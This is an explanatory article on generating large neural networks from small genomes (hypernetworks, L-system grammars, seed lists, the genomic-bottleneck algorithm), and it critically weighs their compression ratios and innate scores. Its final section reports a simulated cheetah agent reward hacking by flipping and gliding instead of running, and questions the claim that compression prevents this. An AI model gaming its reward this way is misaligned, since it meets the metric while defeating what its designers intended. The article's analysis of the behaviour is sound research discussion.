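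On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ha and colleagues used a hypernetwork to generate 12,544 weights from an embedding of four numbers. Accuracy was 99.24 per cent, against 99.28 per cent for ordinary training. The genome includes the hypernetwork's other 4,240 parameters as well as the embedding, because gradient descent also had to learn them for this task. The compression ratio is therefore about 3, compared with 3,136 if only the embedding is counted.

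The savings were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where one hypernetwork generated 36 layers.

| Network | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, trained directly | 563,000 | 6.73% |
| Smaller, generated | 97,000 | 8.02% |
| Larger, trained directly | 2,236,000 | 5.66% |
| Larger, generated | 148,000 | 7.23% |

The compression ratio is about 6 for the smaller network and 15 for the larger. It rises with size because the hypernetwork has roughly 76,000 parameters in both cases, by Ha and colleagues' formula, while each additional block of 2,304 weights needs only one embedding of 64 numbers. With this design, the ratio cannot exceed 2,304/64, or 36, however large the network. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ha and colleagues attribute this to the shared hypernetwork, which forces some similarity on layers that need different kinds of filters.

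A hypernetwork need not be small. Ha and colleagues also built a version meant for flexibility, which changes the main network's weights at every step as it predicts text one character at a time. This version had 4.91 million parameters, compared with 4.25 million for the ordinary network with the same number of units, and it predicted better.

### A grammar that grows the connection matrix

L-systems are sets of rewriting rules that the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced in 1968 to describe the growth of plants and other organisms. Each rule replaces one symbol with several others, and repeating the replacements turns a short string into a long, structured one. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (Stuy and Weddington, 2026) uses such rules to generate a neural network's connections.

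Their decoder starts with four symbols, one for each quarter of the connection matrix. Each symbol expands into four more, dividing its quarter again, and this repeats until every entry is a 0 or a 1. A network of 256 neurons has a 256 × 256 matrix, so it takes eight levels of division, counting the first, to produce all 4⁸ = 65,536 entries. The lowest level of the grammar also sets the connection weights and marks some connections as modifiable by learning.

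Doubling the number of neurons requires one more round, which adds one line of rules with 16 symbols. The genome's length therefore grows in proportion to log₂ *n* for *n* neurons, whereas a connection matrix grows as *n*². Going from 256 to 512 neurons adds 196,608 entries to the matrix but only 32 bits to the grammar, since each of the 16 symbols is one of four letters and so takes 2 bits. The grammar can stay this small because most levels have only four different blocks, however large the matrix is. A bigger network has more copies and arrangements of the same few parts, so logarithmic growth severely limits variety.

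At 256 neurons, the grammar takes about 520 bits. The direct encoding used for comparison takes about 358,000 bits, because for every entry in the connection matrix it stores whether the connection exists and one of 22 weight values.

Stuy and Weddington tested both encodings on simulated animals that searched a walled grid for food. After 1,000 generations, the best animal with a grammar collected an average of 3,802 units of food across eight runs, compared with 1,388 for the direct encoding. Four of the eight direct runs never passed 2,000. When they moved the four best populations of each type to a maze, the grammar populations scored 2,455 and the direct ones 422. In a control, the first generation came from random grammars, but evolution then worked on the full matrices. These runs averaged 1,954, so a well-structured start explains only a small part of the advantage.

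This is good evidence that the grammar suited the task, but the two encodings needed different mutation operators, and part of the gap may reflect how well each operator worked. Learning also changed some connections during the first 800 steps of a life of up to 8,000, so the food count does not measure innate performance alone. The logarithmic growth has been proven for the code, but every network had 256 neurons, and nobody has yet tested whether these grammars still produce good foragers at larger sizes.

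### A network stored as a list of random seeds

The decoders described so far can compress a network only if its weights have some pattern. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) achieved far higher compression without any pattern in the weights. It evolved networks of more than four million weights to play Atari video games from the screen image. Each generation had about 1,000 networks, and the outer loop kept the best 20. The loop made each new network by copying one of the 20 and adding a small random number to every weight, and it carried the best network over unchanged.

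A computer's random numbers normally come from a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Instead of storing four million weights, Such and colleagues stored the seed of the original random network and the seed of each mutation since. If *θ*ₙ is the full list of weights after *n* mutations, then

*θ*ₙ = *θ*ₙ₋₁ + *σ* · *ε*(*τ*ₙ),

where *τ*ₙ is the seed, *ε* turns it into four million random numbers, and *σ* sets the size of the mutation. The decoder rebuilds the network by replaying its ancestry. A mutation just adds another seed to the end of the list, as *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (2019) notes in reusing the method. The list grows with the number of generations and does not depend on the size of the network at all. Such and colleagues report that their final Atari networks were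 compressible by a factor of 8,000 to 50,000.

Over 13 games, these networks played about as well as those from the gradient-based methods of the time. On Frostbite, the evolved networks scored 4,536, against 797 for DQN, a well-known gradient-based method. On Asterix, they scored 1,850 against DQN's 4,359. The comparison is rough because DQN was trained on only a fifth as many frames.

Each weight in such a network is the sum of a random starting value and a long series of unrelated random numbers. Neighbouring weights are no more alike than distant ones, so neither a cosine transform nor an ordinary file compressor would shorten the list of weights. The network still has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the seeds and a program to replay them are enough to reproduce it. This short description exists because the network was built from those seeds. A network trained by gradient descent was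 not, and Such and colleagues state that their technique cannot compress arbitrary networks.

The short list also doesn't simplify the search. Mutation changes all four million weights independently, as in a direct encoding, so there is no reason to expect the seeds to act as a regularizer, as a CPPN or a few cosine waves can.

### Four things to count

The longest Frostbite runs lasted a median of 1,016 generations, so a final network needs at most about that many seeds. Its size in bits can be expressed in several ways.

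| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at 32 bits each | 4,000,000 × 32 | 128,000,000 |
| The seeds at their actual length | 1,016 × 28 | about 28,400 |
| Seeds just long enough to tell siblings apart | 1,016 × 7 | about 7,100 |
| The choices made by selection | 1,016 × log₂(1,000/20) | about 5,700 |

Such and colleagues point out that a seed only has to distinguish one parent's offspring from each other. A parent here has about 50 offspring on average, and seven bits can distinguish 128.

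The **number of parameters** is the least informative measure of a genome's size, because it depends on how the genome is written down. If each of the 1,016 seeds counts as a parameter, the compression ratio is about 4,000. If the same seeds are joined end to end into one very long whole number, the genome has a single parameter and the ratio is four million, even though the network is unchanged.

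Counting the **bits per parameter** resolves that ambiguity, since the seeds take about 28,400 bits however they are grouped. The same check applies to ordinary decimal numbers, because one number with enough digits could store an entire network. Conversely, a 32-bit coefficient that works equally well after rounding to eight bits needs only eight. A ratio of parameters approximates a ratio of bits only when the genome and the weights need similar precision.

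The **number of selection decisions** limits how much information about the task the genome can contain. Keeping 20 networks out of 1,000 is a one-in-fifty choice, which amounts to log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, per generation. Over the whole run, selection can have put only about 5,700 bits of information about Frostbite into the seeds, and probably less, since some of the choices depend on luck. The rest of the 28,400 bits record which random numbers were drawn. This count does not apply to Ha and colleagues' hypernetworks, because gradient descent does not select from a population.

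The **information outside the genome** is the hardest to count, because its size is a poor guide to its usefulness. Such and colleagues' decoder reads its random numbers from a large precomputed table. A 28-bit seed can point to any of 268 million positions, so the table can be far bigger than the network, yet it contains nothing about Atari. In HyperNEAT, by contrast, putting each robot leg's neurons in their own row takes very little space to describe and visibly affects the gait. The network's architecture can also hold useful information. Ha and colleagues' hypernetwork has to generate filters, but the architecture already applies the same filter across the whole picture.

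The random search that Such and colleagues ran as a control provides an extreme case. It draws starting networks and keeps the best without any mutation. One of these networks played Frostbite by jumping down four rows of moving icebergs and back up three times, until it had built the igloo, and then went straight inside. It scored 3,620, and its median on 200 other starts was 3,170. A single 28-bit seed is enough to specify this network, apparently because decent Frostbite players are common among random networks of this architecture. Such and colleagues suggest that some Atari games are easier than they seemed. A high innate score from a tiny genome may therefore be better evidence about the task and the architecture than about the genome.

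The same accounting helps to explain why HyperNEAT could not fully match Clune and colleagues' 81 target weights when 90 per cent of them were identical. The target can be described in about 140 bits. The common value takes ten bits, and each of the roughly eight exceptions takes 6.3 bits to locate and ten for its value. Selection could supply enough information, since choosing one network per generation from a population of 1,000 gives up to 10,000 bits over 1,000 generations. The genome also needed only about 33 parameters, roughly four for each exception and one for the common value, compared with 81 for the direct encoding. The decoder is therefore the likely obstacle, because few small changes to a CPPN alter only one weight.

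## The genomic-bottleneck algorithm

Shuvaev and colleagues described the genomic-bottleneck algorithm in a 2021 preprint and published the final version in 2024. Like HyperNEAT, it calculates the weights of a large network one pair of neurons at a time, but it identifies the neurons by binary labels instead of coordinates. It also uses a separate g-network of fixed shape for each layer of weights and trains these g-networks by gradient descent, whereas HyperNEAT evolves a population of CPPNs.

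### A label for every neuron

The p-network that recognizes handwritten digits has 784 input neurons (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), 800 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. Every neuron has a label of ten binary digits. For each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, the decoder joins the labels of the source and target neurons and feeds these 20 digits to the g-network, which outputs the connection's weight.

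A pixel's label gives its column in five binary digits and its row in another five. Both use Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in exactly one digit. In ordinary binary, 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000, so the labels of these adjacent columns in the middle of the image would differ in all five column digits. In Gray code they are 01000 and 11000, which makes it easier for the g-network to learn similar weights for neighbouring pixels. Some distant columns also differ in only one digit, such as 0 (00000) and 15 (01000). The hidden neurons are numbered from 1 to 800 in ordinary binary, because their order is arbitrary. Each output neuron's label contains a single 1, in a different position for each neuron.

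Shuvaev and colleagues interpret each digit as the presence or absence of a molecular tag on a neuron. The g-network then represents the rules that set the strength of a connection between two cells from their tags. In their preprint, they suggest that one digit could come to separate excitatory from inhibitory neurons. They do not claim that this is a realistic model of development, and it leaves out how an embryo gets the right tags onto the right cells, which is a large part of development. A computer program can produce the labels by counting. The pixel labels also supply some of the image's geometry from outside the genome, much as the layout of the neurons does in HyperNEAT.

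### How 613 numbers generate 636,010

The digit-recognition genome consists of three small g-networks and ten separate numbers. One g-network generates the weights from the pixels to the hidden neurons, and another generates the weights from the hidden neurons to the outputs. The third generates the hidden neurons' biases (adjustable thresholds) and needs only one label as input. The ten numbers are the output biases, which Shuvaev and colleagues store directly because a network to generate them would have more than ten parameters.

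In the smallest version, called GN5, each of the two weight-generating networks has 20 inputs, layers of 10 and 5 neurons, and one output. Counting a weight for every connection and a bias for every neuron after the inputs gives

(20 × 10 + 10) + (10 × 5 + 5) + (5 × 1 + 1) = 210 + 55 + 6 = 271

parameters, or 542 for the pair. The bias network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and one output, which makes 61 parameters.

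| Part of the genome | Parameters | Numbers it supplies to the p-network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network for pixel-to-hidden weights | 271 | 627,200 | 2,314 |
| Network for hidden-to-output weights | 271 | 8,000 | 30 |
| Network for hidden biases | 61 | 800 | 13 |
| Output biases, stored directly | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 613 | 636,010 | 1,038 |

The overall compression ratio of 1,038 therefore comes almost entirely from the first layer of weights. The generated network classifies 79 per cent of new digits correctly before any training of its own, so the 613 numbers carry a lot of information about the task.

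### What the algorithm tries to minimize

Shuvaev and colleagues express the aim as minimizing

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γH*(*G*).

Here *G* is the genome, meaning the parameters of the g-networks. *E*₀(*G*) is the generated p-network's error on the task before any training, so a low *E*₀ means high innate performance. *H*(*G*) is the entropy of the genome, a measure of how much information it contains. The positive number *γ* sets how much extra error is acceptable in return for a smaller genome. The second term is a regularizer because it penalizes complicated solutions.

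In practice, the experiments do not use *γ*. Shuvaev and colleagues use the number of parameters as a stand-in for *H*(*G*), choose the size of the g-network in advance, and then reduce the error as far as possible. Repeating this with several sizes shows how much additional parameters improve innate performance. The method does not penalize the precision of the parameters, which also affects the genome's size in bits.

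### One cycle

The simplest way to reduce *E*₀, according to Shuvaev and colleagues, would be to show the p-network some images, calculate its error, and trace that error back through the generated weights to the parameters of the g-network. They report in the preprint that this was inefficient because the g-network has to generate every weight afresh for each small batch of images, so they alternate between the two networks instead. For the digits, one cycle goes as follows.

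1. Gradient descent trains the p-network on 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set, adjusting each of its weights separately.
2. Gradient descent then trains the g-networks to reproduce the new weights. The training examples are pairs of labels, and the correct answer for each pair is the weight that the p-network now has between those two neurons. To save time, the first-layer g-network sees only about 100,000 of its 627,200 weights in each cycle.
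3. The g-networks generate a complete new set of weights, which replaces the trained ones and becomes the starting point for the next cycle.

The algorithm runs for 500 cycles, starting from a random p-network. The g-networks are trained only on the weights of a p-network that has been trained on digits, never on the images themselves.

A case with two weights shows why one cycle isn't enough. Suppose a p-network has inputs of 1 and 3 and must output 4, so its weights must satisfy *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 4. The genome is a single number, and the decoder gives both weights that value, so the only genome that works is 1. Both weights start at zero, and each round of training runs until the output is correct. Gradient descent changes the second weight three times as much as the first, because its input is three times as large. The genome is then set to the average of the two weights, which is the closest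 fit a single number can give.

| Cycle | Weights after training | Genome after fitting | Output of the regenerated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 and 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.88 and 1.04 | 0.96 | 3.84 |
| 3 | 0.976 and 1.008 | 0.992 | 3.968 |

The first trained network does the task perfectly, but the version that the genome generates loses a fifth of the output. Each new cycle starts from weights that the genome can generate, and training changes them only as much as the task requires, so each cycle cuts the loss to a fifth of its previous size. The cycles approach a network that does the task and that the genome can generate. Large networks usually have many sets of weights that work about equally well, which makes it possible for the real algorithm to approach one that its genome can generate.

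### Why the training is brief

Step 2 fits the weights without accounting for how much each one matters to the task. This can be a problem when no genome of the chosen size generates a perfect network. Suppose the ideal weights are 1 and 2, a squared error in the second adds nine times as much to the loss as the same error in the first, and the genome is again a single number. If each round of training runs to the end, the weights reach 1 and 2, and the genome settles on their average, 1.5. The loss is then 0.5² + 9 × 0.5² = 2.5, whereas the best possible genome, 1.9, gives a loss of 0.9.

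With very brief training, the cycle finds the better answer. Starting from 1.5, a small step of gradient descent raises the second weight nine times as much as it lowers the first, because errors in the second increase the loss more. The average therefore rises until it reaches 1.9. So when training is short, fitting the weights comes close to reducing *E*₀ directly, but when it is long, the g-network only approximates a finished network. The digit experiments are closer to the short case, with a sixth of a pass through the data per cycle. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the p-network for ten passes per cycle, or 5,000 passes over the 500 cycles, so those genomes may be further from the best that their size allows.

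At the best genome in this example, the two weights are still wrong by 0.9 and −0.1 because the decoder can't give them different values. Running the outer loop for longer would not remove these errors. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) claims that an error pattern that survives the bottleneck suggests something fundamental about the task or environment, as opposed to an arbitrary quirk of training. An inherited error may reflect the environment, but it may equally reflect what the decoder can't easily express.

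### Starting a deep network

The plain cycle failed on the p-network for CIFAR-10, which has nine convolutional layers. The early g-networks are nearly random, so the weights they generate are far from useful, and the resulting errors multiply from layer to layer. Shuvaev and colleagues found that the neurons in such a network output only zeros. A small change to any weight leaves the output at zero, so gradient descent cannot improve the p-network, and the g-networks have no better weights to learn.

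Their solution is to phase the g-networks in gradually, which they call weight annealing. At the start of cycle *n*, the p-network receives a mixture of two sets of weights:

*W*ₙ = *ε*(*n*)·*W*ₙ₋₁ + [1 − *ε*(*n*)]·*W̃*ₙ₋₁, with *ε*(*n*) = exp(−*n*/20).

*W*ₙ₋₁ is the weights at the end of training in the previous cycle, and *W̃*ₙ₋₁ is the g-networks' approximation of them. The fraction *ε*(*n*) determines how much of the trained network carries over directly, and it falls from 0.95 in the first cycle to about 0.5 by the fourteenth and below 0.01 by the hundredth. The high early values let the p-network keep learning more or less normally while the g-networks are still too inaccurate to generate it.

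For the first few dozen cycles, part of the network's starting score comes from weights that were copied directly, without passing through the genome. The revised preprint shows a small bump in performance in generations 2 to 7, which Shuvaev and colleagues attribute to the annealing. By cycle 500 the directly copied share is around one part in a hundred billion, too small to affect the final results. But the outer loop did need a temporary way around the bottleneck to get started, and this has no obvious counterpart in animals.

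### How the genome grows with the network

Telling *N* neurons apart takes labels of log₂ *N* binary digits, so ten digits are enough for 1,024 neurons and twenty for about a million. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that the minimum size of the g-network grows in proportion to log *N*, because the length of the labels determines its number of inputs. Doubling the neurons in every layer of the digit network would roughly quadruple the number of connections but add only one digit to each label. Each weight-generating network in GN5 would gain two inputs, which add only 20 parameters.

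They contrast this with two other ways of shortening the description of a network. One is to delete most of the connections and list the rest, but for the human cortex the list would still take up about 260 terabytes. The other is to learn a short list of numbers for each neuron and compute the weights from those, as some hypernetworks effectively do. The genome must then store these lists, so it grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons, *N*. In the genomic-bottleneck algorithm, the neurons' labels follow from a fixed code and take up no space in the genome.

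The claim is correct, but only as a lower limit. The logarithm describes how large a g-network must be to tell neurons apart, and a useful network may need a far larger one. For example, the cortex's 10¹⁰ neurons need 34-bit labels. A g-network shaped like those in GN5, with 68 inputs, has 751 parameters and can assign a weight to each of the 10²⁰ possible connections, but there is no reason to expect those weights to make a working cortex. The same caution applies to Stuy and Weddington's grammar. Also, as long as each layer has its own g-network, the total number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of layers, regardless of their width.

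### Departures from biology

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their outer loop is unlike evolution. The most serious difference is in step 2 of the cycle, where the weights a p-network learned through practice go into the next generation's genome. This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. A spider that gets better at building webs has no known way to write its new synaptic strengths into the DNA of its eggs.

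Their first argument is efficiency. Evolution does not use gradients and is slow, and it succeeds because it works on huge numbers of individuals in parallel over hundreds of millions of years, far longer than a laboratory experiment can run. They also argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution, and they invoke the Baldwin effect, an idea from the 1890s. If animals that learn a certain behaviour quickly leave more offspring, selection favours genomes that happen to produce brains with part of that behaviour already built in, because those animals learn it fastest. Over many generations, less and less remains to be learned, until the behaviour appears without learning. Learned behaviour then seems to have passed into the genome, although only ordinary variation and selection were involved.

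This is a reasonable account of how evolution could reach a similar result. It doesn't show that evolution would produce these particular g-networks, and Shuvaev and colleagues did not test this by running a version with mutation and selection. There is some reason to doubt that evolution would, because the Baldwin effect needs mutations that bring the network a little closer to the target behaviour. In a g-network, the parameters attached to one digit of a label affect every pair of neurons in which that digit is 1, so changing one parameter could alter hundreds of thousands of first-layer weights at once. A similar difficulty kept HyperNEAT from correcting a few exceptional weights.

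The two kinds of outer loop also receive different amounts of information. In each cycle of the digit experiment, the g-networks get more than 100,000 trained weights as targets. Picking the best of 1,000 genomes in each of 500 generations would supply at most about 5,000 bits, by the same count as for the evolved Atari networks. At eight bits per parameter, that would barely be enough to specify GN5. Nature has had far more than 500 generations, so this does not rule out an evolved equivalent. But the model restricts only the size of the genome, not the amount of feedback that shapes it.

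Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, are more guarded in a follow-up, *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, which also trains its genome by gradient descent. They state that the mutations an animal's offspring carry do not benefit from the parents' experience, and they present their model as a proof of concept, not as an accurate picture of evolution. The same caution applies to the earlier algorithm. Its results show that some small genomes can generate competent networks, but not whether blind variation could find those genomes.

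The other large departure is the number of genomes. The digit network uses three g-networks and the CIFAR-10 network uses eighteen, one for the weights and one for the biases of each layer. An animal has a single genome, so its rules have to work in many places at once. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest using one g-network for all the layers to capture what they have in common. That would be more realistic and might compress further, though accuracy fell slightly when Ha and colleagues shared one hypernetwork across 36 layers. The genome here also covers only weights and biases. The experimenter chooses the layers, how they connect, and the p-network's learning rule.

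### Sending the error through to the genome

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained the g-network directly, a method that Shuvaev and colleagues had found inefficient. The error passes back through the p-network into the g-network, so no separate stage copies trained weights. In the first two-weight example above, the output is always four times the genome, so this method means adjusting the genome until it reaches 1, without first finding weights that the genome can't produce.

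The p-network reads a string of binary digits one at a time and has to remember recent digits. In the parity task, it reports whether the last *n* digits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every *n* up to a limit *N*. In the matching task, it compares the latest digit with earlier ones, up to *N* steps back. The network is a chain of modules, each with 20, 40, 60 or 80 recurrent neurons. The first module learns the task for *N* = 2. Once accuracy passes 98 per cent, the program adds a copy of that module, with the same internal and input connections, to handle *N* = 3, and so on.

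The g-network generates only the weights that link each module to the next. Its inputs are the indices of the source and target neurons and the module's position in the chain. Hamidi and colleagues compared this with ordinary training of the same weights, and ran each combination of training method and module size eight times. In both versions, gradient descent also trains the first module and every module's output connections directly. The experiment therefore tests compression of only part of a network, and its scores do not measure innate performance.

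When the weights are trained directly, the number of parameters grows in proportion to *NM*², where *M* is the number of neurons in a module. With the g-network, that number hardly changes as *N* rises and grows much more slowly with *M*. For *N* = 40 and *M* = 80, the chain has 38 links of 6,400 weights each, or 243,200 in total. Judging by its description, the g-network has roughly 3,000 parameters. About 1,600 of these are in learned lists of ten numbers for each source and target index, which replace the fixed binary labels. Shuvaev and colleagues criticize this stored-list design, which makes the genome grow in proportion to *M* rather than its logarithm. The saving was limited with small modules.

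The generated weights were also much simpler. Hamidi and colleagues counted how many simple patterns, or components, they needed to rebuild the weights with 90 per cent fidelity. Across the first 30 modules, the generated weights needed two to six components, while directly trained weights needed more than 20. Within a single module, the generated weights needed three to seven components even with 80 neurons, where a random matrix would need about 40. The average correlation between corresponding connections in different modules was 0.67 to 0.90 when the g-network generated the weights and 0.05 to 0.14 when it did not.

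Hamidi and colleagues interpret this simplicity as a regularizing effect of the bottleneck. They recognize that some of it follows from the design, since a small continuous function that takes the module's position as one of its inputs tends to give similar outputs for different modules. These repetitive networks still solved the tasks as well as the directly trained ones did, which the design did not guarantee.

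They also tested robustness by adding random noise to the linking weights of networks that could handle *N* = 40. The generated networks kept their accuracy better, especially with modules of fewer than 60 neurons. Larger modules were more robust under both methods. I would be cautious about both results.

The noise had the same absolute size for both methods although their weights differ in scale, so it disturbed the network with larger weights proportionally less. The total amount of noise was also the same for every module size. If that total was defined in the usual way, each weight in an 80-neuron module moved only about a quarter as far as each weight in a 20-neuron module, which would make large modules look more robust even if they were not.

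Training through the g-network was less reliable than training the weights directly. Depending on their random starting parameters, some g-networks began solving the tasks quickly, while others stalled before making any progress along the chain. Most recovered within a reasonable number of passes through the data, so Hamidi and colleagues did not change how they chose the starting values. Their version no longer copies finished weights into the genome, but a network's errors during its lifetime still determine exactly how the genome changes, which cannot happen in animals. They propose replacing gradient descent with an evolutionary algorithm in future work, partly to take advantage of the Baldwin effect.

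## What the compressed networks can do before training

Shuvaev and colleagues measured the innate performance of their generated networks on images, video games and a simulated running animal. The image results are the easiest to judge because they have exact scores and a known chance level.

### Recognizing digits and photographs

The two main image tests, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, each have ten categories, so random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. With ordinary training from random weights, the p-network reaches about 98 per cent on MNIST after about 20 passes through the training images. The trained p-network reaches 89 per cent on CIFAR-10. All scores are for images not used in training.

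| Images | P-network parameters | Genome parameters | Compression ratio | Innate score | Trained score | Innate errors ÷ trained errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322 | 94% | 98% | 3.0 |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,353 | 470 | 91% | 98% | 4.5 |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038 | 79% | 98% | 10.5 |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92 | 76% | 89% | 2.2 |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 146 | 72% | 89% | 2.5 |
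| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361 | 56% | 89% | 4.0 |

The 322-fold network misreads 6 digits in every hundred, three times as many as the fully trained network, though Shuvaev and colleagues describe its 94 per cent score as almost equal. If mistakes are independent, the trained network would read a five-digit postcode correctly about 90 per cent of the time, the 322-fold network 73 per cent and the 1,038-fold network 31 per cent.

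For a newborn animal, comparison with a network that knows nothing may matter more than comparison with a trained one. Training raises the digit network's accuracy from 10 to 98 per cent, and the largest genome provides 95 per cent of that gain before training. For the photographs, the largest genome provides 84 per cent of the gain and the smallest 58 per cent. By this measure, the photographs lose more from compression at 92-fold than the digits do at 322-fold. The ratio of errors suggests the opposite because photographs are harder, and even the trained network gets 11 per cent of them wrong, which makes the extra errors look smaller by comparison.

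Adding parameters to the genome brings diminishing returns. Going from 613 to 1,353 parameters removes 12 errors per hundred digits, but the next 620 parameters remove only three.

Even the worst digit score is impressive given how small the genome is. The p-network connects all 784 pixels to each hidden neuron, so 613 numbers are too few to list the incoming weights of even one. Listed directly, 1,973 parameters could specify only two hidden neurons, and a network that small would be very unlikely to tell ten digits apart with 94 per cent accuracy. A small convolutional network would be a stronger baseline, because it reuses the same few weights across the whole image. The article doesn't include that comparison, so it is unclear whether growing a large network from a small genome works better than using a small network.

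Shuvaev and colleagues also report "excellent" compression on two larger image collections, ImageNet-1K and Caltech-256, and take this as confirmation that the approach scales. They describe the result in one sentence and put the scores in an appendix. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 categories and Caltech-256 has about 256, so chance accuracy is well under 1 per cent on both, and "excellent" could describe a wide range of scores.

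Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, a news item from the researchers' own institution, overstates the untrained networks' performance when it claims that they recognize images almost as well as state-of-the-art AI. The trained network that Shuvaev and colleagues use for comparison makes about twice as many errors on the photographs as the best directly trained network in Ha and colleagues' 2016 experiments. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to compete with the state of the art.

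### Where the ability lies

The digit network's innate ability depends on which connection gets which weight. To test whether the genome supplies only a suitable spread of values, Shuvaev and colleagues generated the network at 322-fold compression and then shuffled its weights, which kept the values but put them on the wrong connections. Its score fell from 94 per cent to 10 per cent, which is chance. The spread of values still had some use, since the shuffled network then learned markedly faster than usual. The size of the starting weights matters a lot in practice, and standard methods such as Xavier initialization draw random weights with a spread that suits the network.

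Shuffling the weights does not separate the genome's contribution from that of the pixel labels, but rerunning the whole outer loop with random pixel labels could. The score would probably fall or the genome would have to grow, as with the randomly placed neurons that Clune and colleagues analysed.

Shuvaev and colleagues also analysed the structure of the weights with multidimensional scaling, which tries to place items on a map with few dimensions while preserving the distances between them. For the same accuracy, the generated weights needed fewer dimensions than ordinarily trained weights. Some of this simplicity follows from the design, as it does in the chain of modules that Hamidi and colleagues trained. In that chain, the newest directly trained links were the most complicated, which Hamidi and colleagues attribute to too little training time, while the links from the g-network were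 about equally simple throughout.

With the bottleneck, the patterns in the digit network's weights seemed to resemble Gabor filters, which respond to a small patch of stripes at a particular angle. Without it, they looked more like detectors for individual digits. Stripes and edges occur in all sorts of images, so the bottleneck might favour general features over specific ones. But the resemblance is a visual impression from one network, and the digit genome did not help when Shuvaev and colleagues then trained the p-network on pictures of clothing.

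### A model of why innate ability would spread

Zador argued that a species born nearly competent will outcompete one that has to learn. Shuvaev and colleagues turn this into a small model, in which an animal's chance of surviving depends on how well it recognizes digits. If *p*(*t*) is the probability that the animal is still alive at time *t*, then

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*)·[1 − *α*(1 − *c*(*t*))].

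Here *c*(*t*) is the fraction of correct answers at time *t*, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a mistake is fatal. In this model, an animal that is always right never dies, and one that is always wrong dies with probability *α* at each step.

Suppose that *α* is 0.1 and that two types of animal differ only in their first step of life. The first type is born with a score of 94 per cent, and the second starts at 10 per cent but catches up completely by the second step. The first type survives the first step with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.994, and the second with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. If the two types begin in equal numbers and each survivor leaves the same number of offspring, the second type makes up just over 1 per cent of the population after 50 generations. Shuvaev and colleagues likewise found in a simulation that animals with high innate performance took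 over completely within several dozen generations.

This outcome follows almost directly from the assumptions. Only digit recognition affects survival, the environment never changes, and the innate ability carries no penalty and does not interfere with later learning. The competent genome is also present from the start, so the model does not show how mutation and selection could produce it.

The model's most important assumption is that a mistake is equally dangerous at every age. A parent that feeds and guards its young makes their early mistakes much less dangerous. In the example above, if *α* is 0.01 during the first step, learners still make up about 40 per cent of the population after 50 generations. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth. They offer it as an intuition for why evolution might favour high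 innate performance. It serves that purpose, but it is not evidence about how much of any animal's behaviour is innate.

### Two video games

Shuvaev and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it more reward, because recognizing images from labelled examples is not much like what animals do. The p-network plays BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemy ships and avoids debris. The network has about 3.3 million parameters. It receives the screen image and chooses among nine actions, such as moving left or firing, and its reward is the game score.

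Shuvaev and colleagues tested five genomes, with compression ratios from 492 to 4,120. At 492-fold compression, the generated network played at nearly the trained level from its first game. The researchers judge innate performance to be excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression, where the genome has only about 900 parameters. Results were similar in Space Invaders, with the same architecture and ratios from 496 to 2,855. The comparison between ratios uses the average over the first five games, when learning had already begun, but five games would make little difference to a network that takes several hundred to improve substantially.

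These ratios are much higher than those for images, but the scores are harder to interpret because training only about doubled the BeamRider score. Suppose an untrained network scores 100 points and a trained one 200. A generated network that scores 180 has 90 per cent of the trained score but only 80 per cent of the improvement from training. One that scores 100 has half the trained score even though its genome has contributed nothing. With digits, random guessing gets only about a tenth of the trained score.

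The article plots the game scores without giving exact figures. If the generated BeamRider network does start close to the trained level, its genome contains most of the improvement that training achieved. That improvement was fairly modest, since a network that scores only twice as much as an untrained one has probably not mastered the game. Decent players may also be common among random networks, as Such and colleagues' random search suggested for Frostbite.

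### The running cheetah and reward hacking

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged animal that moves in a vertical plane. The p-network receives 17 numbers describing the positions, angles and velocities of the animal's joints, and sets the turning force on six of the joints. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with the force used. With random weights, the animal flails in place.

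Shuvaev and colleagues report that after several thousand episodes of ordinary training, the agent moves forward well. It sometimes runs conventionally, but more often it tumbles on its head or flips over and glides along its back. They note that some people call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The reward formula does not include staying upright, and these odd movements often earn about as much as proper running.

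The p-network has 6,092 parameters, which the main experiment compresses 4.9-fold, to a genome of roughly 1,240 parameters. The generated animal ran well in its first episode, earning a reward close to the trained level, and higher compression reduced this initial reward only modestly. Shuvaev and colleagues report that animals with compressed networks ran in a conventional way, without tumbling or flipping, both at the start and after further learning. They suggest that compression acted as a regularizer and discouraged reward hacking.

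If compressed networks generally avoided reward hacking, that would matter for AI alignment, but the evidence is thin. The learning curves come from four training runs. The article shows snapshots from sample episodes, but it does not report how many gaits were normal or abnormal. It also gives no rule for telling them apart, which would help with borderline cases such as a run with an occasional slide on the chin. Shuvaev and colleagues write only that the compressed networks "did not appear to engage in reward hacking".

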